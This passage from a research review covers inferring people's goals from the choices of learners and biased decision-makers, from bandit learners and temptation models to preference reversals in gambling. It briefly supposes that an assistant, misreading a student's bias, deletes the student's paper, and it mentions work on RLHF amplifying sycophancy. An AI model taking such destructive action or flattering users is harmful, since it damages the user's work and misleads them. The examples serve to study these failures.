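The near-optimal learner had almost nothing to gain from help, and it did slightly worse with the robot because the robot was imperfectly trained. In four of the five cases, a robot that ignored the person's learning was worse than no robot. Across a dozen simulated learners, regret with help was lower when the learner's first five requests carried more information about the best option (a correlation of −0.82). Learners who chose less randomly were usually easier to help, because randomness hides what they have experienced.

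Assuming the wrong kind of learning could also do harm. The person in the first row lost 2.18 when the robot expected Thompson sampling. However, a robot trained for that person improved the results of all four learners who had room to improve. All the "people" were short programs, and Chan and colleagues call for research into how real people learn. Win-stay-lose-shift also benefits because the set-up lets the robot read a request and then ignore it. When the person's choices took effect directly, switching away from a good option reduced the reward, and the strategy lost much of its advantage.

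In one such version, the robot decided in each round whether to choose an option itself or let the person choose. The trained robot first tried the options evenly to give the person experience, then watched what they chose, and finally took over and chose their apparent favourite. It began by trying the options evenly only when its model of the person included learning.

### What a change in behaviour reveals

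Giles and Chan use an example to explain how a learner can reveal more than an expert. A machine has two buttons. Button A usually gives an apple and button B usually gives a banana, so someone who knows this will press the button for the fruit they like. If both buttons instead give either fruit with equal probability, an expert has no reason to prefer one button, so their choices don't show which fruit they like. But a learner who presses A and gets an apple will tend to press A again if they like apples and try B if they don't. Their second choice reveals their preference, even though they are wrong to think that the button made a difference.

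To use this, the observer has to see which fruit came out. For each possible goal, a program works out how rewarding the person's experiences so far would have been, simulates what they would have learned, and predicts what they will do next. It then gives more probability to the goals whose predictions match the person's behaviour well.

Giles and Chan also constructed a task in which four different goals lead to the same expert behaviour. Watching an expert for 500 attempts did not help distinguish them. When the demonstrator was a learner who chose fairly reliably (β = 5), the probability assigned to the true goal rose to almost 100%.

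Experts were sometimes more informative in ordinary tasks. On a small grid with one hole and two rewards, a learner could reveal more about their goals than an expert if both chose fairly randomly (β = 2), but less if both chose reliably (β = 10). Giles and Chan explain that an expert keeps answering one very informative question, what good behaviour looks like, while a learner answers many less informative ones by reacting to each experience. In small randomly generated tasks, a single attempt by a learner revealed less than one by an expert, but the learner's whole record revealed more.

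The advantage disappeared when the program treated a learner, again simulated, as an expert. The grid task had 25 possible goals, so the true one started with a probability of 4%. After 181 attempts by such a learner, that probability was barely higher. The inference was worst for the earliest attempts, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. Wrong assumptions about the details of the learning process mattered less. For one of the simulated learners, the true goal still reached a probability of at least 20% under most of the learning rules that the program could assume.

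Exploration can also show how strongly someone prefers an option. A viewer who now watches only thrillers might find comedies nearly as good or unbearable, and their current choices would look the same either way. But while they were exploring, they probably gave up sooner on genres they disliked more. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues call recovering rewards from a record of exploration the inverse bandit problem in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021).

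One learner they studied tries all the remaining options equally often and drops an option when its average reward falls behind the best by at least

2 · √(2 ln T / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried each option and T is the total number of choices it will make. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. With T = 10,000, an option that is worse by 0.5 survives about 295 tries, and one that is worse by 0.2 survives about 1,840. An observer who knows the rule can calculate backwards from the number of tries to the difference in value.

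This depends on knowing the learner's rule. Guo and colleagues give the counterexample of a learner who tries options at random for a fixed period and then sticks with the one that looks best. Because the period is the same whatever the options are worth, the record shows which option looked best but not by how much. Knowing only that the learner explores efficiently isn't enough either. The number of times such a learner chooses a worse option is roughly proportional to ln T divided by the square of the gap, but the constant of proportionality varies between options. An estimate that ignores this variation does not become accurate even with an endless record.

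If the learner tries a worse option n times on average, no method of estimating that option's value can guarantee an expected error below 1/(16√n), so halving this limit takes four times as many tries. Efficient learners rarely try bad options, so they leave little evidence of how bad those options are.

Related methods for tasks with many steps also make strong assumptions about how the person learns. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), an observer sees a sequence of the learner's policies and looks for a reward function that explains each change from one to the next. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) instead estimates the policies from behaviour, using a form of behavioural cloning. However, it assumes that the learner improves by small gradient steps of a known size. This may be true of a program, but the step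 size is unknown for a person such as a film viewer.

### Two kinds of learner

Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked what an observer can guarantee without knowing the learner's exact rule. They considered two broad kinds of learner.

A no-regret learner has a total regret of at most f(T) after T choices, where f grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. For example, if f(T) = √T, its total regret after 10,000 choices is at most 100, or 0.01 per choice.

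A Boltzmann learner follows the Boltzmann choice model, but uses its current estimates in place of the true values. At time t it chooses option c with probability proportional to exp(β · r̂ₜ(c)), where r̂ₜ(c) is its estimate of the option's value. The estimates may start out wrong, but they must improve enough that the largest error at each step, summed over the first T steps, is at most some f(T) that grows more slowly than T.

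These definitions describe different kinds of people. A no-regret learner chooses almost nothing but the best option once it has found it, while a Boltzmann learner with a fixed β keeps choosing worse options even when its estimates are perfect. With β = 1 and two options whose values differ by 2, the Boltzmann learner picks the worse one 12% of the time and loses an average of about 0.24 per choice indefinitely. Because it keeps making these mistakes, an observer can measure its preferences.

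The observer, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the predictor, revises its guess about the reward function at every step. They add up its errors in one of three ways:

- The best-response distance is the reward someone would lose by always following the predictor's current favourite option. It depends only on whether that option is a good one.
- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the choice probabilities that follow from the guess with those that follow from the true values.
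- The maximum-norm error is the largest error in the value of any option, so a small error means that the predictor has every value nearly right.

The table shows where the total error provably grows more slowly than the number of choices.

| What the predictor must get right | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best option | Proved, at most 1 + f(T) | Conjectured |
| The choice probabilities | Impossible in general | Conjectured |
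| The value of every option | Impossible in general | Proved |

The proof for the best option is short. The predictor always guesses that the learner's last action is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. The option it rates highest at each step is therefore the learner's previous choice, so it loses what the learner lost one step earlier. These losses sum to at most the learner's regret, which is at most f(T). The predictor also makes one guess before the learner has acted, which adds at most 1 to its loss because rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the situation varies, the predictor can store the last action in each situation, and the limit becomes the number of situations plus f(T).

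This predictor is a behavioural clone with a memory of one action. It finds the best option only in the sense that its average loss goes to zero, and its guess still changes whenever the learner experiments.

To see why the other two measures fail for a no-regret learner, suppose that a viewer picks thrillers every evening from the first. Thrillers might be worth 1 and comedies 0, or both might be worth 0.5. The viewer has no regret in either case, and the record is identical. If the predictor guesses the midpoint, 0.75 for thrillers and 0.25 for comedies, both values are off by 0.25 in either case. Any other guess is further from the truth in at least one case. The error recurs at every step, so the total grows in proportion to T and more data does not help. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem because their observer knows how the learner explores, whereas this viewer chose well by luck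 on the first evening and never explored.

For the Boltzmann learner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that the total error in the choice probabilities grows no faster than β√(kT), where k is the number of options, and that a similar limit holds when the situation varies. They proved that a limit on this error would also limit the best-response distance. Their proved limit already gives some protection, since a predictor whose values are all within 0.1 of the truth can't favour an option that is more than 0.2 worse than the best. But that limit divides by the probability of the rarest choice, so unlike the conjectured limits, it becomes very loose if the learner hardly ever picks some option.

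### How early choices wash out

In the proved result, the predictor counts how often the learner has chosen each option and finds the values that would produce those frequencies in the Boltzmann model. For two options, the difference between their values is ln(P / (1 − P)) / β, where P is the fraction of times the learner chose the first option.

Suppose that β = 1 and that a viewer values thrillers 2 points above comedies but doesn't know it yet. They choose their first 100 films by tossing a coin and the next 900 according to the true gap, picking a thriller 88% of the time. On average they choose about 843 thrillers out of 1,000, and the formula gives a gap of 1.68. If they make 9,900 choices after the coin tosses instead of 900, the estimate rises to 1.96. Discarding the first 100 choices would give 2 in both cases, but the predictor isn't told when the coin tosses stopped.

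With 1,000 choices, the early period lowers the estimate by 0.32, while chance typically moves it by only about 0.08. A second viewer with the same history would therefore probably give a similar underestimate. The error shrinks only because each viewer stops guessing, so the random guesses become a smaller part of the record.

All these guarantees assume a fixed goal that the learner converges on. If the viewer's estimate of the gap got stuck at 1, a longer record would bring the predictor's estimate closer to 1. The predictor can't distinguish a permanent mistake from a preference, and if the goal keeps changing, it ends up averaging choices made for different reasons. The predictor also has to know β in advance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their model is also unrealistic because a perfect Boltzmann learner would have to estimate every value exactly.

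Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, chose a more modest target, which is what the learner currently believes. They argue that, without further information, an observer can recover nothing else about the rewards from the actions of someone who is still learning. In their main model, the probability of choosing option a is

q(a) = v((μ(a) − κ) / σ(a)),

where μ(a) is the learner's current estimate of the option's value, σ(a) is how uncertain the learner is about it, and κ is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The function v turns any number into a probability, and one choice for it is the cumulative normal distribution. The observer can calculate σ(a) from how often the learner has tried each option, provided that they know how uncertain the learner was at the start and how noisy the rewards are. Inverting the formula for two options and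 subtracting one result from the other removes κ and leaves the gap that the learner believes in.

For example, suppose the learner chooses thrillers with probability 0.8 and comedies with probability 0.2, and the uncertainties are 0.1 and 0.3. The inverse of the cumulative normal distribution gives 0.84 and −0.84, so the believed gap is 0.1 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.84 = 0.34. If the observer estimated the first probability as 0.79 instead, the result would be about 0.014 lower. When the learner has almost settled and the true probability is 0.99, an equal misestimate changes the result by nearly eight times as much. Petriconi and colleagues therefore restrict the method to rounds in which the learner is still exploring, which become rarer as the learner improves. The probabilities are also hard to estimate, because one viewer makes only one choice at a time. Petriconi and colleagues tested the method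 on simulated data.

### Estimating skill and goals together

Unlike the film viewer, a person steering a robot by remote control may know exactly what they want and still steer badly. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) estimates the person's goals and skill at the same time.

One method represents a person's goals as a list of weights, for example on taking a short route and on avoiding restricted areas. It represents their skill as a single number called the temperature, which works in the opposite direction to β in the Boltzmann model, so a high temperature means many poor choices. For each combination of weights and temperature, the method calculates how likely the person's route would be, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of that combination. A detour might show that the person wanted to avoid an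 area or that they made a mistake, and the calculation allows for both.

In simulations, the error in the value of the resulting behaviour was about 100 times larger when the program assumed the wrong level of skill than when it estimated skill and goals together. The joint method's error was about six times as large when the program's list of candidates didn't include the true combination of skill and goals.

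Carreno-Medrano and colleagues then applied the method to six real people. Each had drawn preferred roads and restricted areas on the plan of a simulated warehouse and then steered a robot across it once. The program rated three of them as more skilled than the others. One of the less skilled users took 176 steps, changed direction 39 times and broke their own rules about road directions 40 times. The program inferred that this person cared about taking a short route and staying on the roads. The best route for those goals was sensible even though the demonstration was clumsy. It took 110 steps, changed direction three times and stayed on the roads throughout.

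But there was no record of what the users wanted, so the test shows only that the inferred goals were plausible. Some were doubtful. The program inferred that two users gave no weight to avoiding restricted areas, although they had themselves marked those areas as places where the robot must not go. For a third user, it could not distinguish between a skilled driver who didn't care about roads and an unskilled one who didn't care about restricted areas. One journey per person was not enough to distinguish lack of skill from lack of interest.

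The method also assumes that skill stays the same throughout the task, so it doesn't cover someone who improves along the way. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues list this as a problem for future work.

### Testing the assumption on real bidders

Researchers have tested the no-regret assumption on people in online advertising auctions, where advertisers bid repeatedly for space next to search results. How much each advertiser values a click is private, and researchers usually infer it by assuming that all advertisers already respond perfectly to each other's bids. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) instead assumed only that bidders learn well enough to have little regret, and applied this to data from Microsoft's search advertising.

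For any guess at how much a bidder values a click, an analyst can calculate how much better the bidder could have done with a different bid. If the bids would be very costly for someone who valued a click at 10 cents but sensible for someone who valued it at 50 cents, 50 cents is the better guess.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2016) tested the assumption that players learn to keep their regret low, using a controlled auction game in which they knew how much each player valued a click. The assumption held for players with high values, but players with low values bid too much, and their regret stayed high.

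*A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017) uses the same experiment to test a less strict method. It averages all the candidate values, with weights that fall exponentially as regret rises, instead of choosing the single value with the least regret. If the only candidates are 20, with a regret of 1, and 30, with a regret of 2, the weights are 73% and 27% and the estimate is 22.7. This allows for bidders who have not learned perfectly, but it still assumes that a value with lower regret is more likely to be the true one. The game consisted of 1,500 auctions, which gave the low-value players plenty of opportunity to learn. An analyst who assumed that they had learned would look for a value that made their bids sensible, and would probably conclude that clicks were worth more to them than they were.

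## People whose mistakes are consistent: telling a goal from an error

Alice wants to eat healthily and takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but the route passes a doughnut shop and she goes in. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses this example to show how much an inferred goal depends on the mistakes an observer allows for. Alice may keep making this mistake even with practice. If she gives in every time, observing more of her walks will only make her seem fonder of doughnuts.

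### Temptation and false belief

Another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where Alice started. Someone who wanted doughnuts would have gone there, and someone who wanted the café would have kept walking. A Boltzmann model can explain her walk only by treating part of it as random error.

Evans and colleagues model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Suppose that k = 1, doughnuts are worth 6 and the café is worth 10. The nearer branch is three steps away, the branch on her route four and the café five. At the start, these options are worth 6/4 = 1.5, 6/5 = 1.2 and 10/6 = 1.67, so Alice heads for the café. At the door of the branch on her route, the doughnuts are worth 6 and the café, one step further on, is worth 10/2 = 5, so she goes in. The researchers call Alice naive because she does not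 foresee that she will change her mind. A sophisticated person with the same preferences foresees this and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

Under this model, Alice must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not much more, because she gave in to the doughnuts on the way. False beliefs allow other explanations. She may have wanted doughnuts all along and not known about the nearer branch. The longer route passes a closed noodle shop, so a person who takes it may be avoiding temptation, or may want noodles and think the shop is open. The program therefore assigns probabilities to combinations of preferences, beliefs and impatience.

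Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with those of human observers. In one experiment, 120 people knew that the walker was well informed and had already seen two walks that suggested a liking for the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best for the longer one. Another 71 people, without this information, wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the program also ranked these explanations higher.

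In the last experiment, 50 people saw three walks by the same person, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the people agreed. A version of the program that did not model temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. The paper gives a margin of 7 percentage points for the human figure, but with 50 people that is only about one standard error, and a split of 27 to 23 could occur even if people in general were evenly divided. People did more than count visits, but they did not agree on what the walker wanted. Their answers also cannot show who was right, and Evans and colleagues call for other ways to evaluate such programs.

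### Every goal fits

Evans and colleagues decided in advance which mistakes were possible. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can learn about someone whose rationality is unknown. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill and biases. Their observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more data would not help.

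For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output that behaviour.

Suppose Alice is at the door of the shop and can only go in or walk on. She goes in, and at least four explanations fit her choice.

| Planner | Value of going in | Value of walking on | What would help Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
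| Rational: chooses the higher value | 1 | 0 | Bringing her doughnuts |
| Anti-rational: chooses the lower value | −1 | 0 | Steering her past the shop |
| Indifferent: goes in whatever the values are | 0 | 0 | Nothing, because she has no goal |
| Tempted: adds 2 to anything she can have at once | 0 | 1 | Steering her past the shop |

Each explanation predicts her action perfectly, but how to help her depends on which one is true. Watching her in more places does not show which one that is, because an observer can always assign a value of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and so describe her as perfectly rational. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward gives the anti-rational explanation, and the indifferent planner can reproduce any behaviour.

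Because of this ignorance, a helper who picks an action for Alice could lose her as much as 2 if both values can be anywhere between −1 and 1. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that extends this result to longer tasks. Whatever a system does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

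### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

When several explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation.

Suppose the shortest program that produces all of Alice's behaviour has 1,000 lines. A planner and a reward function that explain her behaviour can't be much shorter, because adding a few lines to apply the planner to the reward function would give a program that produces the same behaviour. The indifferent explanation needs the 1,000 lines and an instruction to ignore the reward. The perfectly rational one needs the 1,000 lines and a few more that reward whatever action they produce. Both are therefore about as short as any explanation can be. Any explanation can also be turned into its anti-rational counterpart by adding two minus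 signs, so we can't use length to tell a goal from its opposite either.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic explanation would be much longer, because it has to state how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If they are right, choosing the shortest explanation would favour the wrong ones. Their other results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the correct explanation had the shortest code.

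People still infer each other's goals, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how rational they are, and cannot have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

Knowing how a person reached a decision may help to tell their goal from an error. In one example, a poker player with a strong hand matches the bet of a confident opponent. She may want the money, having calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, having judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. An observer who saw her calculation could work out her goal if they could tell what each part of the calculation referred to.

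### Learning the biases from data

Assuming that people are nearly rational excludes the anti-rational planner, but it does not identify the goal exactly. If we know only that Alice's choice was worth at most 0.5 less to her than her best option, going in may be her favourite option or may be worth 0.5 less than walking on.

An observer could also learn how a person plans from tasks where the person's goal is known, then apply this to tasks where it is unknown. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested both ideas in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They worried about assuming the wrong bias. For example, a student might expect to finish a paper in two weeks, take much longer and work through the night to meet the deadline. An observer who attributes this to impatience might conclude that the student enjoys working at night, and a helpful assistant might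 then delete the paper so that the student could write it again.

The researchers simulated walkers on maps of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which held rewards or penalties. The walkers either planned optimally or had one of five biases, such as giving in to temptation, looking only a few steps ahead, or underestimating the chance of slipping. In half of the tests, the walkers also made random errors. Each test used 8,000 demonstrations by walkers who all planned in the same way.

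One method learned how the walker plans from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. A second method, which used no known rewards, started with a neural network trained to plan like an optimal walker, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together. The table averages the published results across the different walkers. "Reward recovered" is the share of the maximum reward that an agent would earn by pursuing the inferred goal.

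| Method | Reward recovered, no random errors | Reward recovered, with random errors | Correct predictions of moves on new maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal walkers | 87% | 47% | 59% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann walkers | 75% | 85% | 59% |
| Network that learns the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 60% |
| Network that starts as an optimal planner and adjusts | 87% | 86% | 61% |
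| Same network without the optimal start | 3% | 3% | 69% |
| Exact calculation that assumes nearly optimal walkers | 96% | 48% | 24% |

The network without the optimal start predicted the walkers' moves best but recovered almost none of their goals, which illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The exact calculation predicted moves worst but recovered the most reward from walkers without random errors, even though most of them were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality worked because the observer learns where the best square is if a walker eventually reaches it, however odd the route.

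Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. This is true of the walkers without random errors, but when walkers also made random errors, both learning methods did far better than the exact calculation. All the walkers were programs, however, and each kept the same bias on every map. Shah and colleagues doubt that people carry the same biases from one kind of task to another.

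### What uncertain decisions reveal

A doctor's decisions about doubtful cases reveal more about her values than her decision to treat an obvious heart attack, since almost any doctor would do the same for the heart attack. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) analyses decisions made under this kind of uncertainty.

Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having a heart attack, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected loss of (1 − q) · c, and not treating has an expected loss of q · (1 − c). Treating is better when q is greater than c. If the doctor treats patients whose risk is above 20% and no others, c must be 0.2, so she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If every patient's risk were either 0% or 100%,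 any threshold in between would produce the same decisions, so no method could find c.

To estimate c to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, it is enough to observe

ln(2/δ) / (p · ε)

decisions, where p measures how common cases near the threshold are. With risks spread evenly from 0 to 1 (p = 1), 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738.

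The method can also handle some systematic mistakes. A doctor in a hurry might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, learning c takes about as many decisions as it would without the mistake. If the observer has to work out which measurements she uses, it may still be possible to identify c under an extra technical condition, but halving the error in the estimate can take four times as many decisions instead of twice as many.

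These results don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Laidlaw and Russell assume that a correct decision is always better than a wrong one, which excludes the anti-rational doctor. They also assume that the doctor makes the best use of the information she considers, and that she and the observer both know the true probabilities, which a novice may not. Suppose a trainee believes every risk is twice as high as it is, and treats patients once she believes their risk has reached 40%, when it is really 20%. An observer who uses the true risks will conclude that she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when she actually considers it only 1.5 times as bad.

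Some mistakes are easier to identify by asking the person. If a smoker who wants to quit still chooses cigarettes every day, those choices alone suggest that they like smoking. The forum post *Learning (meta-)preferences* proposes that a system should count something as a bias only if the person would regard it as one. But people's views on their own rationality depend on who is asking and how, and the post warns that a system could influence the answer through its choice of questions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

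### The cost of a slightly wrong model

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that it can. When actions vary continuously, as the force of a push does, a person can behave almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation and the observer can still infer a badly wrong goal. The squared error in the inferred reward parameters can exceed half of the largest possible squared error.

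The proof constructs a person who differs from the model only at the exact forces in the recording. These are a negligible part of the range, so the model remains very accurate overall, but they are all that the observer sees. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist. They proved a more encouraging result for behaviour that responds smoothly to rewards:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/s) · D,

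where D is the average KL divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and the model's, and s measures how strongly behaviour depends on the reward. Roughly speaking, the condition is that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. The researchers give a simple navigation task that violates it. With s = 2 and D = 0.01, the squared error is at most 0.01 on average, so a typical error is at most about 0.1.

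For a person with false beliefs about how the world works, they showed that D is at most

2 · A · R · Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where A is the number of actions, R the largest reward, γ the discount factor and Δ the largest error in the person's beliefs about what an action will lead to. This guarantees that the problem disappears as the beliefs become accurate, but the limit is very loose. With five actions, R = 1, γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.01, it is 10. A model that assumed people chose among the five actions completely at random would never have a D above ln 5, or about 1.6.

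The experiments were more reassuring than the formula. Hong and colleagues simulated short-sighted people, people with false beliefs and people who were still learning, in small grid worlds and a lunar landing game. More accurate models of these people consistently led to smaller errors in the inferred reward, and no small error in a model produced a disastrous inference.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which errors are harmless even with unlimited data. One criterion requires the inferred reward to rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order as the true reward. They prove that a model meets this criterion exactly when the person behaves as the model would predict for a different reward function with the same ranking. For example, with unlimited data a wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards, so the observer still ranks behaviour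 correctly.

A wrong model can also mislead an observer who learns from comparisons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four answers in two groups. People's choices between the groups favour the first on average, measured in log-odds, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores favour the second because the choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that a consistent shift in people's judgements becomes part of the learned reward even when the formula fits.

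One approach is to trust some judgements less than others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues against using a single rationality parameter β for a person or a question, and treats bias as a property of the particular response. But a lower β still does not show the direction of the bias.

### A novice's wrong picture of the task

Many of a novice's consistent errors come from false beliefs about the task. Suppose a prize worth 1.2 lies beyond a dangerous stretch, and a safe stop nearby is worth 1. The novice thinks the chance of getting through is 90%, but it is 50%. The novice goes for the prize because they expect an average return of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. An observer who assumes the novice knows the true odds will conclude that the prize is worth more than 2, since half of its value must exceed 1 to justify the risk. A robot that acts on this conclusion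 will take the same risk, for an average return of 0.6 instead of 1.

Hong and colleagues found consistent mistakes when ten people played the landing game. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the landing pad was off-centre. The unknown goal was the pad's position, so an observer who assumed the players were experts could easily place it too close to the middle. The researchers trained a clone on all the players' records, then mixed it with a nearly optimal player in different proportions to make models of varying accuracy. The closer the model was to the clone, the smaller the error in the inferred position. But the test also used the clone in place of the real players, so the best model was accurate by construction.

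An observer who knows what mistakes a novice makes may learn more from the novice than from an expert. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person standing near a hole with a different reward on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, but an over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which one is larger.

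An observer can find out what a novice believes by using exercises with a known goal, such as keeping a pole upright. Because the novice does not want to drop the pole, a push in the wrong direction must come from a lack of skill or a false belief. The observer can then apply this knowledge to tasks with unknown goals, if the novice misunderstands both in the same way. Adding more novices will not help if they all share the misunderstanding, as the volunteers in the pendulum study may have done in their blind spots.

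Experience does not always correct a false belief either. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) criticises methods that expect errors to clear up with more data, and asks whether behaviour can identify a bias at all. It cites evidence that people learn more from good results than from bad ones. Suppose that an option wins or loses 1 point equally often, and that someone adjusts their estimate of its value twice as strongly after a pleasant surprise as after an unpleasant one. The estimate will settle around 1/3 instead of the true value of 0, however much they practise.

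If the novice improves, the observer's estimate of them becomes outdated. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) studies an algorithm that assists a person who gives the features of a case the wrong weights. Even if the algorithm's estimate of those weights is correct at first, the estimate becomes inaccurate as the person learns. Misjudging a person's weight by ε can change the estimated harm from their error by up to 2ε · g + ε², where g is the distance between the person's weight and the correct one. With ε = 0.1, the maximum change is 0.03 for someone who is nearly right (g = 0.1) and 0.21, seven times as much, for a novice who is far off (g = 1).

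## Choices between options on which people have no settled view

The trainee doctor and the players of the landing game wanted something definite, but their mistakes hid it. Experiments on gambling suggest that people sometimes have no definite preference between two options, because the one they rank higher depends on how they are asked.

### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

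In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) paired bets worth about the same on average. One bet was fairly safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. The table shows how often each combination of choice and prices occurred.

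| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When students had chosen the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 83% of the time. When they had chosen the long shot, they put a higher price on the safe bet only 6% of the time. The students were not indifferent between the bets. On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), those who chose the safe bet rated their preference at 3.10 when they later reversed it and 3.06 when they didn't.

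Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether random error could explain this. Suppose that the safe bet is truly better for the student in a fraction p of cases, and that students misreport their preference at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. If a, b, c and d are the four cells of the table, read left to right and top to bottom, the error rates cancel out and leave

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

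For this table the result is 0.295. But p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half, so no error rates fit the data.

To explain the reversals, the researchers proposed that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little for the long shot. When people choose between bets, they have no such starting point and compare the bets feature by feature. A second experiment with 49 pairs supported this: the size of the prizes affected only prices, and the size of the possible losses affected only choices. Reversals were less common in this experiment because students named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept, and no longer overpriced the long shots.

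In the third experiment, 14 students played the bets for money after long individual instructions. They made every choice and named every price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. Six still priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic published an interview with a student who chose the same safe bet three times. He priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. His choices alone or his prices alone would have suggested a settled preference.

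The experimenter could exploit this. At his last prices, the student would buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, which he preferred, and sell that for 400, leaving him with neither bet and 150 points poorer. Of the 11 students interviewed, six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. The researchers explained the trick to the other five, of whom three then changed and two refused. One student said his valuation of the long shot had changed because "it wasn't being compared with something".

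A system would rank the safe bets slightly higher if it learned from these students' choices, but the long shots far higher if it learned from their prices. Jeon and colleagues treat both kinds of answer as evidence of the same underlying values, so pooling them would produce a ranking that depended mainly on how many of each kind the system had.

### Constructed or discovered

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, moved the experiment from the college laboratory to Las Vegas. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the reversals by changing the method, for example by paying people according to their decisions. Collins and James (2015) describe the effect as robust to these changes. Payment even appeared to strengthen it, although later work has questioned the measure of reversals behind that finding.

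Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, argued that people frequently construct a preference while answering, instead of reporting one they already had. He based this on the fact that equivalent ways of asking often produce different orderings of the options, whereas theories of rational choice assume the ordering will be the same. He also asked in what sense preferences exist if the ordering depends on the method.

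Plott took the opposite view in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people have coherent preferences, but an unfamiliar task can hide them. With enough practice and good enough incentives, people work out what they want, and their choices come to reflect it.

Some evidence supports him. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, tested the effects of incentives, repetition and feedback in and outside markets. Collins and James report that Grether and Cox made reversals less common. In one set of repeated auctions, comparing people's opening prices with their choices showed the familiar reversals, but the difference in dollars had shrunk significantly by the final round. In some experiments, the reversals that remained after repetition and feedback went about equally in both directions,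 so practice had made a systematic error closer to a random one.

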